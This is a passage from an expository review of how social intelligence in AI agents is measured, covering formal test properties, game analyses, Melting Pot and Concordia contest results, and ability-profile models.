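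Including every possible agent in the population would avoid favouritism, but there are astronomically many and no obvious way to weight them. A small set lets a specialist score well by exploiting its quirks. Agents could instead be weighted by how likely they are to be present where a program will work, such as customers of various kinds. The score would then be a useful prediction, but only for that setting. The Darwin-Wallace distribution replaces this choice with a process of selection, but the result still depends on the games. In the first population above, selection would remove cooperators fastest and favour agents that always blame. Always blaming would lose its lead over tit-for-tat if cooperators became rarer than tit-for-tat players, so the ranking could depend on when the process stopped.

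The definition also counts only how well an agent acts, with no separate credit for understanding others. It does not include language, although agents can signal to one another through their moves. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo considered giving agents extra actions that others could see immediately, instead of a ready-made communication system, which would favour agents that already knew it.

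The formula is the same for people, apes and programs, but they need different ways to observe and act, and any game set in a space also tests spatial skill. A tester could in theory subtract the contribution of spatial skill from the score, but Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo consider this very difficult. A person and a program with equal scores may therefore differ in social ability, so the formal definition does not guarantee measurement invariance.

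### Can simple test cases contain real company?

Another objection is that tests of this kind may contain no truly social partners. Alexander's *Extended subdomains* generalises a problem that Hernández-Orallo and Dowe raised in 2010. Benchmarks usually consist of simple test cases, or cases that a simple procedure generates. The other characters in an Atari game, for instance, are simple automatons. An intelligent character would be far more complex than the game itself, and a randomly written one would almost certainly be unintelligent.

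Alexander objects to the plan of filling the places in an environment with randomly generated agents. If their code is completely random, almost none will be intelligent. A generator that often produced intelligent agents would be nearly as hard to build as general artificial intelligence, which the test is supposed to help researchers achieve. The objection has less force against a hand-picked population, since a tester can include people or existing programs, but choosing partners by hand introduces a bias of its own. Alexander remarks that it would be arbitrary to judge a Martian by how well it can raise a human baby, and fairer to ask how well it can raise a baby of its own kind.

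The proposed remedy is to let test cases simulate the agent under test. An "extended" Atari game can run a copy of the player's code to determine what the player would do in any situation, and can use that copy as a partner or opponent. The player's program needs no changes because it interacts with an extended game in the same way as any other game.

Alexander proves that for any procedure that takes an agent and produces a test case containing it, such as "play *Super Breakout* with this partner", there is a single extended test case in which the partner is a copy of whichever agent is being tested. The proof is to write a test case that runs the procedure on the tested agent's code. This test case is about as complex as the procedure itself, because the tested agent supplies the partner's intelligence.

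Alexander argues that an agent can interact socially with a copy of itself. A learning agent's behaviour depends on its history, so a copy with a different history can behave like a different agent. In one example, which takes only ten or twenty lines of code, the agent plays rock-paper-scissors against a copy that trains twice on every move. A more ambitious test could contain a community of copies, each with its own training.

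Testing each agent with copies of itself ensures that intelligent agents have intelligent partners, but the scores are hard to compare because each agent has different partners. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that always cooperates and one that plays tit-for-tat both get 1/3 with their copies, although agents that always blame would exploit the first and not the second. An agent that always blames gets −1/3 with its copy, even if it would do very well among other people's programs.

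Another problem is that a less intelligent player could get the better score. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that chooses at random averages 0 against any opponent, while a good learner may lose to a copy of itself that has trained twice as much. Alexander argues that a good learner should still try other strategies, because random play would fail to exploit flawed opponents. That is true, but the learner would gain this advantage only in games against those opponents.

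It is also unclear whether such tests measure social intelligence in particular. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues use environments that simulate the agent to measure how well the agent takes account of its own behaviour. Alexander suggests that the social environments among them might yield a formal measure of social intelligence, but does not know how to identify them.

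The method also requires the agent's code or some other way to predict its behaviour in any situation. Alexander notes that this makes the method practical for programs but virtually impossible for people, since even a perfect genetic clone would lack the person's lifetime of experience. The method therefore cannot put people and machines on the same scale, which was one of the aims of the universal tests.

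## Checking five games as tests of social intelligence

An environment is not social just because it contains several agents. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo illustrate this with two agents that each have to escape their own copy of the same maze and cannot see or obstruct each other. A tester could reward each agent for its own result, adjust the rewards so that one agent's gain is the other's loss, or give both agents the average. With the average, the agents always get the same score, and a slow partner lowers it. But neither agent has anyone to understand or influence, so the scores still measure skill at mazes.

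Their formula for social intelligence accepts such an environment, so they set out properties that a game and its population of partners should have. They then checked five existing games for these properties: matching pennies, the prisoner's dilemma, predator-prey, Pac-Man and RoboCup Soccer.

### Properties of a social test

Action dependency is the extent to which an agent behaves differently with different partners. To calculate it, a tester takes every pair of different line-ups, u and v, and checks whether the agent's sequence of actions changes from one to the other:

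action dependency = Σ w(u) × w(v) × d(u, v) / Σ w(u) × w(v)

Here w is the weight of a line-up, and d is 1 if the actions differ and 0 if they are the same. The result is 0 for an agent that ignores its partners and 1 for an agent that acts differently in every line-up. Reward dependency uses the same formula, but d is 1 if the agent's average reward differs.

Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma with three equally weighted partners: one that always cooperates, one that always blames, and one that plays tit-for-tat. If the agent plays tit-for-tat, it acts differently with the blamer than with the other two. Its actions therefore differ for two of the three pairs of partners, and its action dependency is 2/3. An agent that always blames has an action dependency of 0. Yet both agents have a reward dependency of 2/3, because each gets the same average reward from two of the partners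 and a different one from the third.

Reward dependency therefore shows that partners affect the agent's score, but not that the agent responds to them. The mazes with averaged rewards have reward dependency, and a learning agent in one of them might also show some action dependency, because its partner's results alter the rewards it learns from. With this choice of d, an agent that reacts to others only in its first few moves can get the same value as one that reacts throughout. A social test needs high values on both properties, but they do not prove that anything social is happening.

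The next property is whether the agents' rewards align or conflict. For each pair of places in a game, the tester correlates the two rewards across line-ups, then averages the correlations over all pairs. A pair's correlation is 1 for teammates, who always receive the same reward, and −1 for opponents in a two-team game where one side's gain is the other's loss.

This average can be the same for very different games. Predator-prey has one prey and three predators, which gives three pairs of teammates and three pairs of opponents, so the average is 0. A game in which nobody affected anybody else's reward would also get 0. For RoboCup Soccer, with five players a side, Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo give 0 as well, but their formula gives (20 − 25) / 45, or about −0.11, because there are 20 pairs of teammates and 25 pairs of opponents.

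A test should also discriminate between agents. To check this, a tester puts two agents in the same position in the same line-ups, one after the other, and records how often their rewards differ. If most agents get the same reward, the tester learns little about any of them.

The last social property is the benefit of anticipating others, which Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo describe as an approximation to having a theory of mind. Nobody can anticipate an opponent that moves at random, so they use one as the baseline:

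benefit = (reward against this opponent − reward against a random opponent) / 2

For each agent, the measure for opponents uses the opponent in the population that gives the largest benefit. The measure for teammates compares the total reward of two agents playing together with what each gets beside a random teammate. Both measures assume that an agent does better with a predictable partner because it predicts that partner, but it may do better for other reasons.

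### Three agents that beat each other in a circle

Even if a game discriminates well, it may not put agents in a consistent order. Suppose agent A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. Whichever agent is ranked first then loses to one ranked below it.

The formal definition would still give each agent a score, but their ranking would depend on the population. Suppose a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and an agent draws with a copy of itself. Then A's score is the weight of B minus the weight of C, B's is the weight of C minus the weight of A, and C's is the weight of A minus the weight of B.

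| Agent under test | Equal weights | 20% A, 50% B, 30% C | 50% A, 30% B, 20% C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B | 0 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| C | 0 | −0.3 | 0.2 |

C comes first in one population and A in the second, although no agent has changed. The scores are correct as averages, but they cannot predict who will win a particular match. For example, C scores lowest in the second population but still beats A, the top scorer.

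To measure how common such circles are, Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo consider agents three at a time. Strict grading is the weighted share of cases in which the three can be ordered so that each beats everyone below it. Partial grading also allows draws. They give the example of football leagues, where two teams may repeatedly draw while a third regularly beats one and loses to the other. Those three teams can be ordered under partial grading but not under strict grading.

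### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the coins match, and player 2 wins if they differ. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1. The game repeats, and each player sees the other's previous moves.

Its main strength is efficiency. Every move has an immediate consequence, so a few dozen rounds usually give a good estimate of how one player does against another. It can also reward skill. In a 2011 tournament between programs, only those that detected patterns in their opponents' play did better than chance. Some researchers have proposed the game as an intelligence test in its own right.

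The problem is that a random player scores the same against any opponent. Suppose player 2 shows heads with probability p. If player 1 shows heads, player 1's expected reward is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. If player 1 shows tails, it is 1 − 2p. A random player does each half the time, so its average reward is 0 whatever p is. The same is true when the random player is player 2, and the opponent also averages 0.

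This causes two problems. A program that looks for patterns and gets them wrong can score below 0, which is worse than a program that does no thinking at all. If all the partners are random, every agent scores 0, so the test cannot distinguish the most capable agent from one that always shows heads.

The game also shows the weakness in the measure of anticipation, since a player can score well without anticipating anything. If both players always show heads, player 1 wins every round. Against a random opponent the same player would average 0, so its benefit is (1 − 0) / 2, or 0.5, which is the highest value possible in this game.

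Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo reject matching pennies mainly because it is too narrow. The players' interests are completely opposed, so it cannot measure cooperation. They add that a program built only for this game may beat people without having any wider social ability.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma does best on the practical properties. Its two places are identical, so a tester needs to try an agent in only one. A short test also gives dependable results. The relation between the players can change as they play, because the correlation between their rewards depends on their strategies and can be anything from −1 to 1. Most of the other games fix this correlation in advance.

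With a well-chosen population of partners, every agent's reward also depends on which partner it plays with. If the population has one agent that always cooperates and one that always blames, any agent averages at least 1/3 with the first and at most −1/3 with the second. No population can guarantee this in matching pennies, because an agent that plays randomly averages 0 against any partner.

A bad choice of partners can make the game useless, however. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo conjecture, without a proof, that some population would give every agent the same score. A single type of partner is enough to confirm this. Let it cooperate with probability 3/4 if the agent under test cooperated in the previous round, and with probability 1/4 if the agent blamed. The long-run averages are:

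Always cooperating: 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × (−1) = 0

Always blaming: 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × (−1/3) = 0

Every other strategy also averages 0. An agent that blames instead of cooperating gains 2/3 immediately but lowers the partner's chance of cooperating in the next round by 1/2. The partner's cooperation is worth 4/3, so the agent's expected loss is also 2/3. The test therefore measures nothing about the agent, even though the partner responds to everything the agent does.

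The prisoner's dilemma was judged to measure too little. Each player is a team of one, so the game cannot show how well an agent works with teammates. Some simple strategies also limit any opponent to a low score. For instance, even the best player averages only −1/3 against an opponent that always blames. However, low scores are a problem only if they hide differences between agents, which a tester could avoid by including other opponents.

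### Predator-prey and Pac-Man

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo analyse a version of the predator-prey game played on a four-by-four grid with some cells blocked. The prey starts in one corner and the three predators in the others. The predators have six moves to catch the prey, which they do if one of them enters its cell. The winning side averages 1 and the losing side −1.

Unlike the two simpler games, this one requires both competition and teamwork, because the predators have to coordinate with one another and anticipate the prey. By an approximate calculation, an agent's reward would differ in nearly half the comparisons between line-ups, given well-chosen partners.

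The game also does well on partial grading, which never falls below 1/2, but much of this is automatic because half the pairs of places are teammates, who always get the same reward and therefore draw. For the same reason, strict grading can never exceed 1/2. These values reflect how the game awards points and give little evidence that it ranks agents by ability.

The decisive problem is that the game cannot distinguish between agents above a certain level of skill. Once the predators coordinate well enough, they always catch the prey. An agent that took each of the four places equally often among capable partners would win as a predator and lose as the prey. It would score 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × (−1), or 0.5, and so would a far more capable agent. A single episode is also unreliable, since a small change in the first moves can reverse the result, but the game is short enough to repeat many times.

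Some of these findings depend on the version of the game. Researchers usually test agents only as predators, and doing so would change several of the values. A larger grid or a faster prey might raise the level at which the game stops distinguishing between agents, although Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo did not test this.

Pac-Man is a similar chase, but the main player is usually the prey. The player moves through a maze collecting pills while four ghosts try to catch it. Certain pills let the player chase the ghosts for a short time. If each ghost is controlled by an agent, the game mixes competition and teamwork, which is also the main strength of predator-prey. It also has the same flaw, because four capable ghosts make the player's efforts useless.

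Pac-Man's scoring is also a problem. The player keeps earning points for as long as it survives, so the reward has no upper limit and one very long game could dominate an average. Dividing the points by the time taken would fix this, but it would change the aim of the game, because a player might then do best by collecting pills quickly and getting caught. The score also takes a long time to stabilize, because the decisive part of a game comes late, when few pills remain and they are far apart. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo conclude that Pac-Man offers nothing important that predator-prey lacks.

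### RoboCup Soccer

RoboCup Soccer is a competition in which teams of robots or simulated players play football. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The game's main strength as a test is that it can challenge even highly skilled agents. Better opponents attack and defend more skilfully, which makes the match harder, so a tester can find suitable opponents for agents at many levels.

It is also the only one of the five games in which an agent can limit what another agent can do. When one robot knocks another over, the fallen robot can only get up. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo consider this kind of influence socially interesting and would like tests to include more of it, though a robot needs little understanding of another to knock it over.

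RoboCup fails as a test of social intelligence because it also measures other abilities. A player has to predict how the ball will move after a kick, and a team that does this well may beat one that cooperates better. Luck also affects the result, at least with physical robots, and the same two teams can finish with a different score each time they meet. The positions within a team are not equivalent either, since the goalkeeper plays by different rules.

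### Why none of the five is valid

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo judge that none of the games is a valid test of social intelligence. Their ratings are as follows.

| Game | Bounded rewards | Places equivalent | Reliable | Efficient | Why it is not valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | Yes | No | No | Yes | Too little: competition only |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Too little: no teammates |
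| Predator-prey | Yes | No | No | Yes | Only low levels of ability |
| Pac-Man | No | No | No | No | Only low levels of ability |
| RoboCup Soccer | Yes | No | No | No | Too much: also skill with moving objects |

The support for these findings varies by game. For matching pennies, the values of all the social properties calculated are proved. For the prisoner's dilemma, everything is proved except the conjecture about discrimination. The predator-prey results include proofs, one conjecture and five approximations, while all those for Pac-Man and RoboCup are informal estimates. Validity is a matter of judgement for all five games, because no formula can establish that a game captures what people mean by social intelligence.

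The reliability ratings are also questionable. Matching pennies is rated unreliable because everyone gets the same result against a random player, but a score that is always 0 is perfectly repeatable. The problem is that the game fails to distinguish between players. It is also described elsewhere in the same analysis as able to reach high reliability very quickly.

### How partners can ruin a game

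How well a game tests social intelligence depends as much on the other players as on the rules. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo work out what happens to each property if a tester chooses the worst possible population. In all five games, action dependency and reward dependency can then fall to 0, so no agent's behaviour or reward depends on who else is playing.

This result is less surprising than it sounds. For matching pennies, the proof uses a population of two agents that both always show heads. No agent could respond differently to one than to the other, because they behave identically, and the same construction works in any game. A tester can avoid this problem by choosing partners that behave differently. The random players in matching pennies and the responsive partner in the prisoner's dilemma are more serious examples, because each makes every agent score the same for a less obvious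 reason.

Choosing a bad population harms a test more than choosing a good one improves it. Even with the best population, action dependency can remain at 0 in nearly every game, because no choice of partners can make an agent pay attention to them. The best partners for one property may also be wrong for another. For example, a population that makes rewards vary widely may not give the most consistent ranking of agents. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo calculated the best values for each property separately, but a real test would have one population, so its values would probably lie somewhere between the extremes.

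They suggest starting with partners of modest ability and replacing them with more capable ones as the agent's level becomes clearer. This would reduce the problem of partners who are so good or so bad that the agent's actions hardly matter. Two agents might then face different partners, so a tester would have to adjust the agents' scores before comparing them.

The better game they outline has at least two teams of at least two agents each, so it involves both teamwork and competition. Each agent should affect the others' rewards and, to some extent, what the others can do. Rewards should have fixed limits, and no simple strategy should be best for everyone. The game should also take place in many spaces, to stop agents from specialising in one. This requirement is in tension with the objection to RoboCup, because moving through unfamiliar spaces demands abilities that are not social. Varying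 the spaces prevents an agent from memorising one maze, but it may give more weight to general skill at mazes.

The properties also don't measure communication between teammates, misleading an opponent, or how much a player contributes to its team's reward, all of which people would expect a social test to cover.

### Practical requirements for a test

*Instrumental Properties of Social Testbeds* (Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo, 2015), a shorter paper, restates the practical requirements: validity, reliability, efficiency, bounded rewards and symmetry between places. It treats measuring too little and measuring too much as separate failures of validity, and a test can have both. RoboCup on its own, for example, measures too much because it requires skill with a ball, and too little because it covers only the social situations that arise in football.

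Symmetry needs a special definition when a game has teams. Suppose agents 1 and 2 play against agents 3 and 4. If agents 2 and 3 swap places, they also change teammates, so there is no reason to expect the same results. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo therefore count a game as symmetric if all the teams are the same size and the results stay the same when agents swap places within a team or whole teams swap places.

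They define reliability as closeness to the true score, which is a stricter standard than giving the same result each time. The error of a test is the average squared difference between its result and the true score. This error comes from bias, which pushes every result in the same direction, and from random variation. A longer test reduces the variation but does not remove a bias caused by choosing the wrong mix of games.

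One suggested formula for turning this error into a reliability score is e^(−error), which is surprisingly lenient. Suppose an agent's true score is 0.47 and a biased test always gives 0.76. The error is 0.29², or about 0.084, so the reliability is about 0.92. That coefficient would be excellent in most psychological research, but this test gives the wrong score every time.

Efficiency is reliability divided by the time the test takes, and this ratio favours very short tests. If all true scores lie between −1 and 1, a procedure that ignores the agent and always reports 0 has an error of at most 1, so its reliability is at least e⁻¹, about 0.37. If it takes one second, it is far more efficient than a perfect test that takes a minute. A tester would do better to set a minimum reliability and then look for the fastest test that reaches it.

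The 2015 paper concludes that these requirements are not enough to assess a test, and that researchers also need to analyse how the agents interact and how far a game involves cooperation or competition. For example, the two separate mazes can meet all five requirements except validity, which nobody can calculate. With averaged rewards, they have bounded scores and equivalent places, and with enough repetition they can give reliable results quickly.

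## Scoring artificial agents with unfamiliar partners: Melting Pot

Melting Pot, a suite of tests that Google DeepMind released in 2021, uses many games and many sets of partners because no single game covers many kinds of social situation. Artificial agents first learn a game by trial and error, then play it with partners they have never met.

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, call each test a scenario. A scenario combines a game world, including its map, objects and rules, with a set of unfamiliar partners called the background population. The agents under test are called the focal population. Developers can train their agents in the game world for as long as they like, but not with the background population, so the agents cannot memorise those partners' habits in advance.

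The first version of Melting Pot had 21 game worlds and about 85 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to over 50 worlds and 250 scenarios. The players' interests are completely opposed in some games, identical in others, and partly shared in most.

The partners are also trained agents. The designers give a partner a particular habit by rewarding that habit during training. They can also combine several habits with simple rules, for example to make a partner that cleans a river only when others are cleaning. They can therefore create a new test by changing the partners, without building a new game.

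In resident scenarios, the focal agents are the majority and have to cope with a few unfamiliar background agents. In visitor scenarios, they are the minority and may need to adapt to the majority's conventions. In both cases, the score is the average return per focal agent, where an agent's return is its total reward over one episode of the game, and the background agents' rewards do not count.

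### A scenario in Clean Up

Clean Up has seven players, who get one point for each apple they collect. The apples grow more slowly as a nearby river becomes polluted, and stop growing if the pollution gets bad enough. Everyone benefits from a clean river, but a player has to leave the orchard to clean it, so each player would rather have somebody else do it.

In the scenario "Visiting an altruistic population", three focal agents join four background agents that spend most of their time cleaning and rarely eat. According to Leibo and colleagues, the focal agents should eat apples and leave the cleaning to the others. If the three focal agents collect 100, 80 and 60 apples, the focal return is their average, 80, regardless of how many apples the background agents get.

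Agents that always eat fail in another scenario, where four focal agents join three background agents that never clean. If the focal agents don't clean either, the apples stop growing. In a third scenario, the background agents alternate between 250 steps of cleaning and 250 steps of eating, and the focal agents do best by eating while the others clean and cleaning while the others eat. No fixed habit works in all three scenarios, so agents that adjust to their partners get a higher average score.

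### Rescaling and averaging the returns

Points in one game are not comparable with points in another, so Leibo and colleagues rescale the returns in each scenario so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. The worst is usually an agent that acts at random, and the best is usually an "exploiter" trained on the test scenario itself. If the random agent averages 10 apples and the exploiter 110, a focal return of 80 becomes (80 − 10) / (110 − 10), or 0.7. The final score is an average over scenarios.

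Unusual reference agents can distort this scale. Agapiou and colleagues found that in the game Coins, the random agent scores so badly that every other agent looks good. If the random agent gets −200 and the best agent gets 10, an agent that never cooperates and gets 0 has a rescaled score of 200/210, or about 0.95. In one cooking scenario, the random agent did better than all the trained ones because it stayed out of its competent partners' way.

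The number of scenarios in each game also affects the average. In the 2023 Melting Pot contest, 9 of the 22 practice scenarios used Clean Up and only 3 used Allelopathic Harvest, a game about planting berries. If all scenarios count equally, Clean Up accounts for 41% of the score and Allelopathic Harvest for 14%.

The early results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how much a ranking can depend on technical details. A learning method called A3C came last of three in 2021, and a modified version came first in 2022. Agapiou and colleagues think the main reason was an added component that helps an agent learn when rewards vary widely in size, which has little to do with understanding others.

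Both studies also tested agents trained to maximise the whole group's reward. These generally scored lower than selfish agents, although in Clean Up only the group-minded agents did much better than chance. Leibo and colleagues explain that some group-minded agents had learned only to cooperate, so uncooperative partners could exploit them. On average, however, the background agents earned more alongside group-minded agents than selfish ones, so an agent can be a better partner but get a lower Melting Pot score.

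### How contestants exploited their partners

The 2023 contest had the same problem. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) defined cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, but the contest ranked entries by focal return alone, which measures only how well agents achieve their own goals.

In the final round, 23 teams competed in 51 unseen scenarios based on four games. Eight teams beat the organisers' best reference method. The winning agents followed a separate set of rules that their programmers had written for each game, and had not learned any of their behaviour.

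In Clean Up, the winning team's agents lined up along a wall at the start. After 35 steps, the two nearest the water became cleaners and the rest collected apples. A cleaner could switch to collecting apples if it saw enough other players in the water. In Territory, where players earn points by claiming walls, the agents fired a beam to signal their teammates and treated a neighbour that did not respond as an outsider. Videos of the contest entries show two focal agents killing the only background agent and then sharing the territory.

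Trivedi and colleagues found that entries with high focal returns often left the background agents with low returns, especially when the entries used handwritten rules. These entries had to pay attention to others to tell allies from strangers. If social intelligence is defined as expected reward among other agents, exploiting strangers is a legitimate way to score well, and it is a flaw only in a contest meant to reward cooperation.

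An agent also needs allies present to benefit from recognising them. In a resident scenario, most of an agent's companions come from the same entry, so different entries play with different partners. An agent that relies on a secret signal to recognise allies may do much worse as a lone visitor.

Leibo and colleagues had already proposed reporting the background agents' return as a second measure. Based on the contest, Trivedi and colleagues similarly recommended several measures of social welfare. They also concluded that they should have ranked teams on each game separately, because the top two did extremely well in a few games and very badly in others.

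### Inferring abilities from the demands of each scenario

An average return cannot show why an entry did well. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, introduced a method for this called a measurement layout. It is a statistical model that predicts an agent's performance by comparing its abilities with the demands of a task. For a single ability, the probability of success might be

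P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − demand))

| | Demand 1 | Demand 2 | Demand 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability 1 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Ability 2 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Ability 3 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

Nobody can observe the ability, but an analyst who knows the demands can estimate it from the results. If an agent succeeds 73% of the time at demand 1 and 27% of the time at demand 3, its ability is probably close to 2. The calculation starts with a range of possible abilities and gives more weight to those that make the observed results likely. It produces an estimate with a margin of uncertainty, which the analyst can use to predict results on other tasks.

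Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, applied a simpler version to the Melting Pot contest. The organisers had recorded only whether each of 16 demands, such as reciprocity or forgiveness, was present in a scenario, so there was no level of demand to subtract. Instead, the model gives each entry an ability between 0 and 1 for every demand, plus a "base chance". It calculates the expected score by multiplying one factor per demand, using the matching ability if the demand is present and the base chance if it is absent. Because the factors are multiplied, strength in one ability cannot fully compensate for weakness in another.

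Suppose there are only two demands, reciprocity and following conventions, and an entry gets these average scores:

- With neither demand, it scores 0.64. The base chance is therefore 0.8, because 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.
- With reciprocity only, it scores 0.40. Its reciprocity ability is 0.40 / 0.8, or 0.5.
- With conventions only, it scores 0.56. Its ability to follow conventions is 0.56 / 0.8, or 0.7.

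The model then predicts a score of 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.35, in a scenario with both demands.

The published model has seven demands: behaving prosocially with newcomers, being a visitor, time pressure, following conventions, teaching, forgiveness, and reciprocity. Tešić and colleagues dropped the other nine because each either duplicated another demand or was not associated with lower scores.

### How well the profiles predict scores

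Tešić and colleagues fitted a separate model to each entry, using most of its scores, and tested it on the rest. For most entries, the model predicted better than guessing the entry's average score. Two standard machine-learning methods that give no ability profile did slightly better than the model. For several entries all the methods predicted poorly, so the researchers interpreted a profile only if the model explained more than 25% of the variance in the test scores.

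The test probably used the same scenarios as the fitting. Most entries had 816 scores, 16 from each of the 51 scenarios, with 653 used for fitting and 163 for testing. Neither number is a multiple of 16, so at least one scenario must have contributed to both sets. If the split was random, nearly all of them did. A model can do well on such a test by predicting more episodes of the scenarios it was fitted to, even if it can't predict scores in new situations.

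An earlier analysis by Trivedi and colleagues comes closer to a test on new scenarios, because it used only one average score per scenario. The squared prediction errors they list for eight entries average 0.055 for guessing the entry's mean, 0.026 for the measurement layout and 0.013 for a standard machine-learning method, though their own summary gives somewhat lower figures. The layout included the four games themselves as demands, so part of its success came from capturing which game an entry was good at. The machine-learning method had the advantage of being trained on all eight entries together.

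### Prosocial ability and contest rank

Tešić and colleagues found that some lower-scoring entries were better than higher-scoring ones at the prosocial abilities of reciprocity, following conventions and dealing with newcomers. Teaching, forgiveness and time pressure hardly distinguished the entries. The clearest difference was in the base chance, which was higher for the top entries.

The table compares Team 1's entry, which Trivedi and colleagues name as the best by overall score, with Team 10's, which is among the eight weakest.

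| | Team 1 | Team 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial with newcomers | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| Being a visitor | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| Time pressure | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Following conventions | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Teaching | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Forgiveness | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Reciprocity | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Base chance | 0.84 | 0.76 |

Comparing Team 1 and Team 10 on reciprocity ability alone is misleading because of how the formula uses the base chance. Tešić and colleagues describe the base chance as the probability of success when there are no demands. In their formula, however, it counts once for each of the seven absent demands, so the expected score with no demands is the base chance to the seventh power, or about 0.29 for Team 1 and 0.15 for Team 10. If reciprocity is the only demand, the expected scores are about 0.14 and 0.13, so Team 1 is still marginally ahead despite its much lower reciprocity ability.

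The model estimates an ability by dividing out the base chance, so a weak entry can get a higher ability estimate than a strong one for the same performance. If Team 1 and Team 10 both scored 0.13 in scenarios that demanded only reciprocity, Team 1's ability would be about 0.38 and Team 10's 0.67. This effect may partly explain the finding that lower-scoring entries had better prosocial abilities.

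The expected scores still support the more modest conclusion that Team 1's lead is large when there are no labelled demands and almost disappears when reciprocity is needed. Tešić and colleagues suggest that the leading entries may have specialised in situations where cooperation helped little. This would fit the winner's handwritten rules, but a high base chance could also come from general skills, such as finding the shortest path to an apple.

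### Whether the labels are right

A profile is more useful than an average for finding weaknesses and for predicting performance when the mix of demands changes. Both uses depend on accurate demand labels. If a scenario labelled "forgiveness" is difficult because of its map, the model's estimate of an agent's ability to forgive will measure its skill with that map instead.

Partner choice, time pressure and ostracism occurred in the same contest scenarios, so no analysis of the scores could tell them apart. Tešić and colleagues kept the label "time pressure", but the ability it refers to could just as well be partner choice. Teaching and sanctioning were also indistinguishable. "Visitor" describes an agent's position in a scenario and doesn't necessarily correspond to a single ability.

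Tešić and colleagues also used the scores to choose the labels. A demand should make a scenario harder, so they kept only labels associated with lower scores. This removes labels that do not work as intended, but does not show that the remaining ones are correct, because a label can be associated with low scores only because it appears in difficult games. The model did not include the games, and they acknowledge that the games may have biased the results. For example, Team 1's low reciprocity could partly reflect its poor results in the prisoner's dilemma.

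Some demands appear in only a few scenarios, and the model counts repeated episodes of one scenario as separate evidence. More episodes make it clearer how well an entry performs in those scenarios, but not whether it would show the same ability in others.

A newer application of measurement layouts, *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), kept only the 16 capabilities whose labels passed a reliability check. This is an improvement, although consistent labels can still be wrong. A stronger check would change one demand while keeping the game and everything else the same, and test whether scores change as the model predicts.

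### The Concordia contest for language agents

The agents in the Melting Pot contest could not talk to one another, but the Concordia contest, held at the NeurIPS research conference in 2024, tested agents that use a language model to talk and act in written stories. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

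The characters' interests partly conflict in all five settings. Merchants haggle over fruit, friends choose a pub, workers decide whether to strike, two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders, and contestants on a reality show play games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Another language model acts as game master and determines what happens when an agent attempts an action, and a model also scores the outcome. The results therefore depend on these models as well as on the agents.

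To discourage exploitation, the organisers designed most scenarios so that an agent could do well only by finding outcomes that also benefited others. A high score is therefore better evidence of cooperation than a high score in Melting Pot, provided the organisers judged correctly what counts as cooperating in each scenario. The organisers also included some uncooperative partners to test whether agents would let themselves be exploited.

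The 25 teams that submitted final agents all had to use the same small language model, Gemma 2 9B. They could change only the surrounding code, which handled things like memory, prompts and calculations. The contest therefore compared ways of using one model from 2024, and its results are weak evidence of how well current models cooperate. The average score was 0.426, on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest). Only five agents clearly beat a baseline called the rational agent.

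Smith and colleagues labelled the demands of each setting before the contest began, so the results could not influence the labels. The average agent's expected score was 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. These lower scores are only weak evidence that the labels are correct, because there were only five settings. "Coordination" applied only to the pub setting and "convention following" only to the reality show, so the lower scores for these two labels could be due to other difficulties in those settings.

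Smith and colleagues also fitted measurement layouts. Persuasion was the main ability that set the best agents apart from the baseline, and the worst agents were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour. The layouts predicted scores about as well as a simple linear model and less well than a more flexible one. For some agents, all three models predicted scores less accurately than simply guessing the agent's average.

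One aim of the contest was to establish consensus on how to measure cooperation, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* page. The results show that this is difficult. The official ranking used Elo ratings, a system from chess based on wins and losses, and Smith and colleagues recalculated it with four other methods. An entry called taehun_cgcal came fourth by Elo, but from joint second to thirteenth by the other methods.

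Changing partners made an even bigger difference. In the final, the top five entries and the rational agent played with one another, and taehun_cgcal came first by every method reported. The previous Elo leader, in2ai_megamind, came last by Elo, below the baseline, and fourth by the other methods. Some of this may be chance, since in2ai_megamind led taehun_cgcal by only 24 points before the final, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 53% of the time.

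Several contestants also reported that their agents scored much higher in the practice scenarios than in the 14 unseen ones. Smith and colleagues think the agents may have adapted too closely to the practice scenarios. If so, the low scores do not show the limit of what the language model could do.

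## Giving theory-of-mind tests to language models

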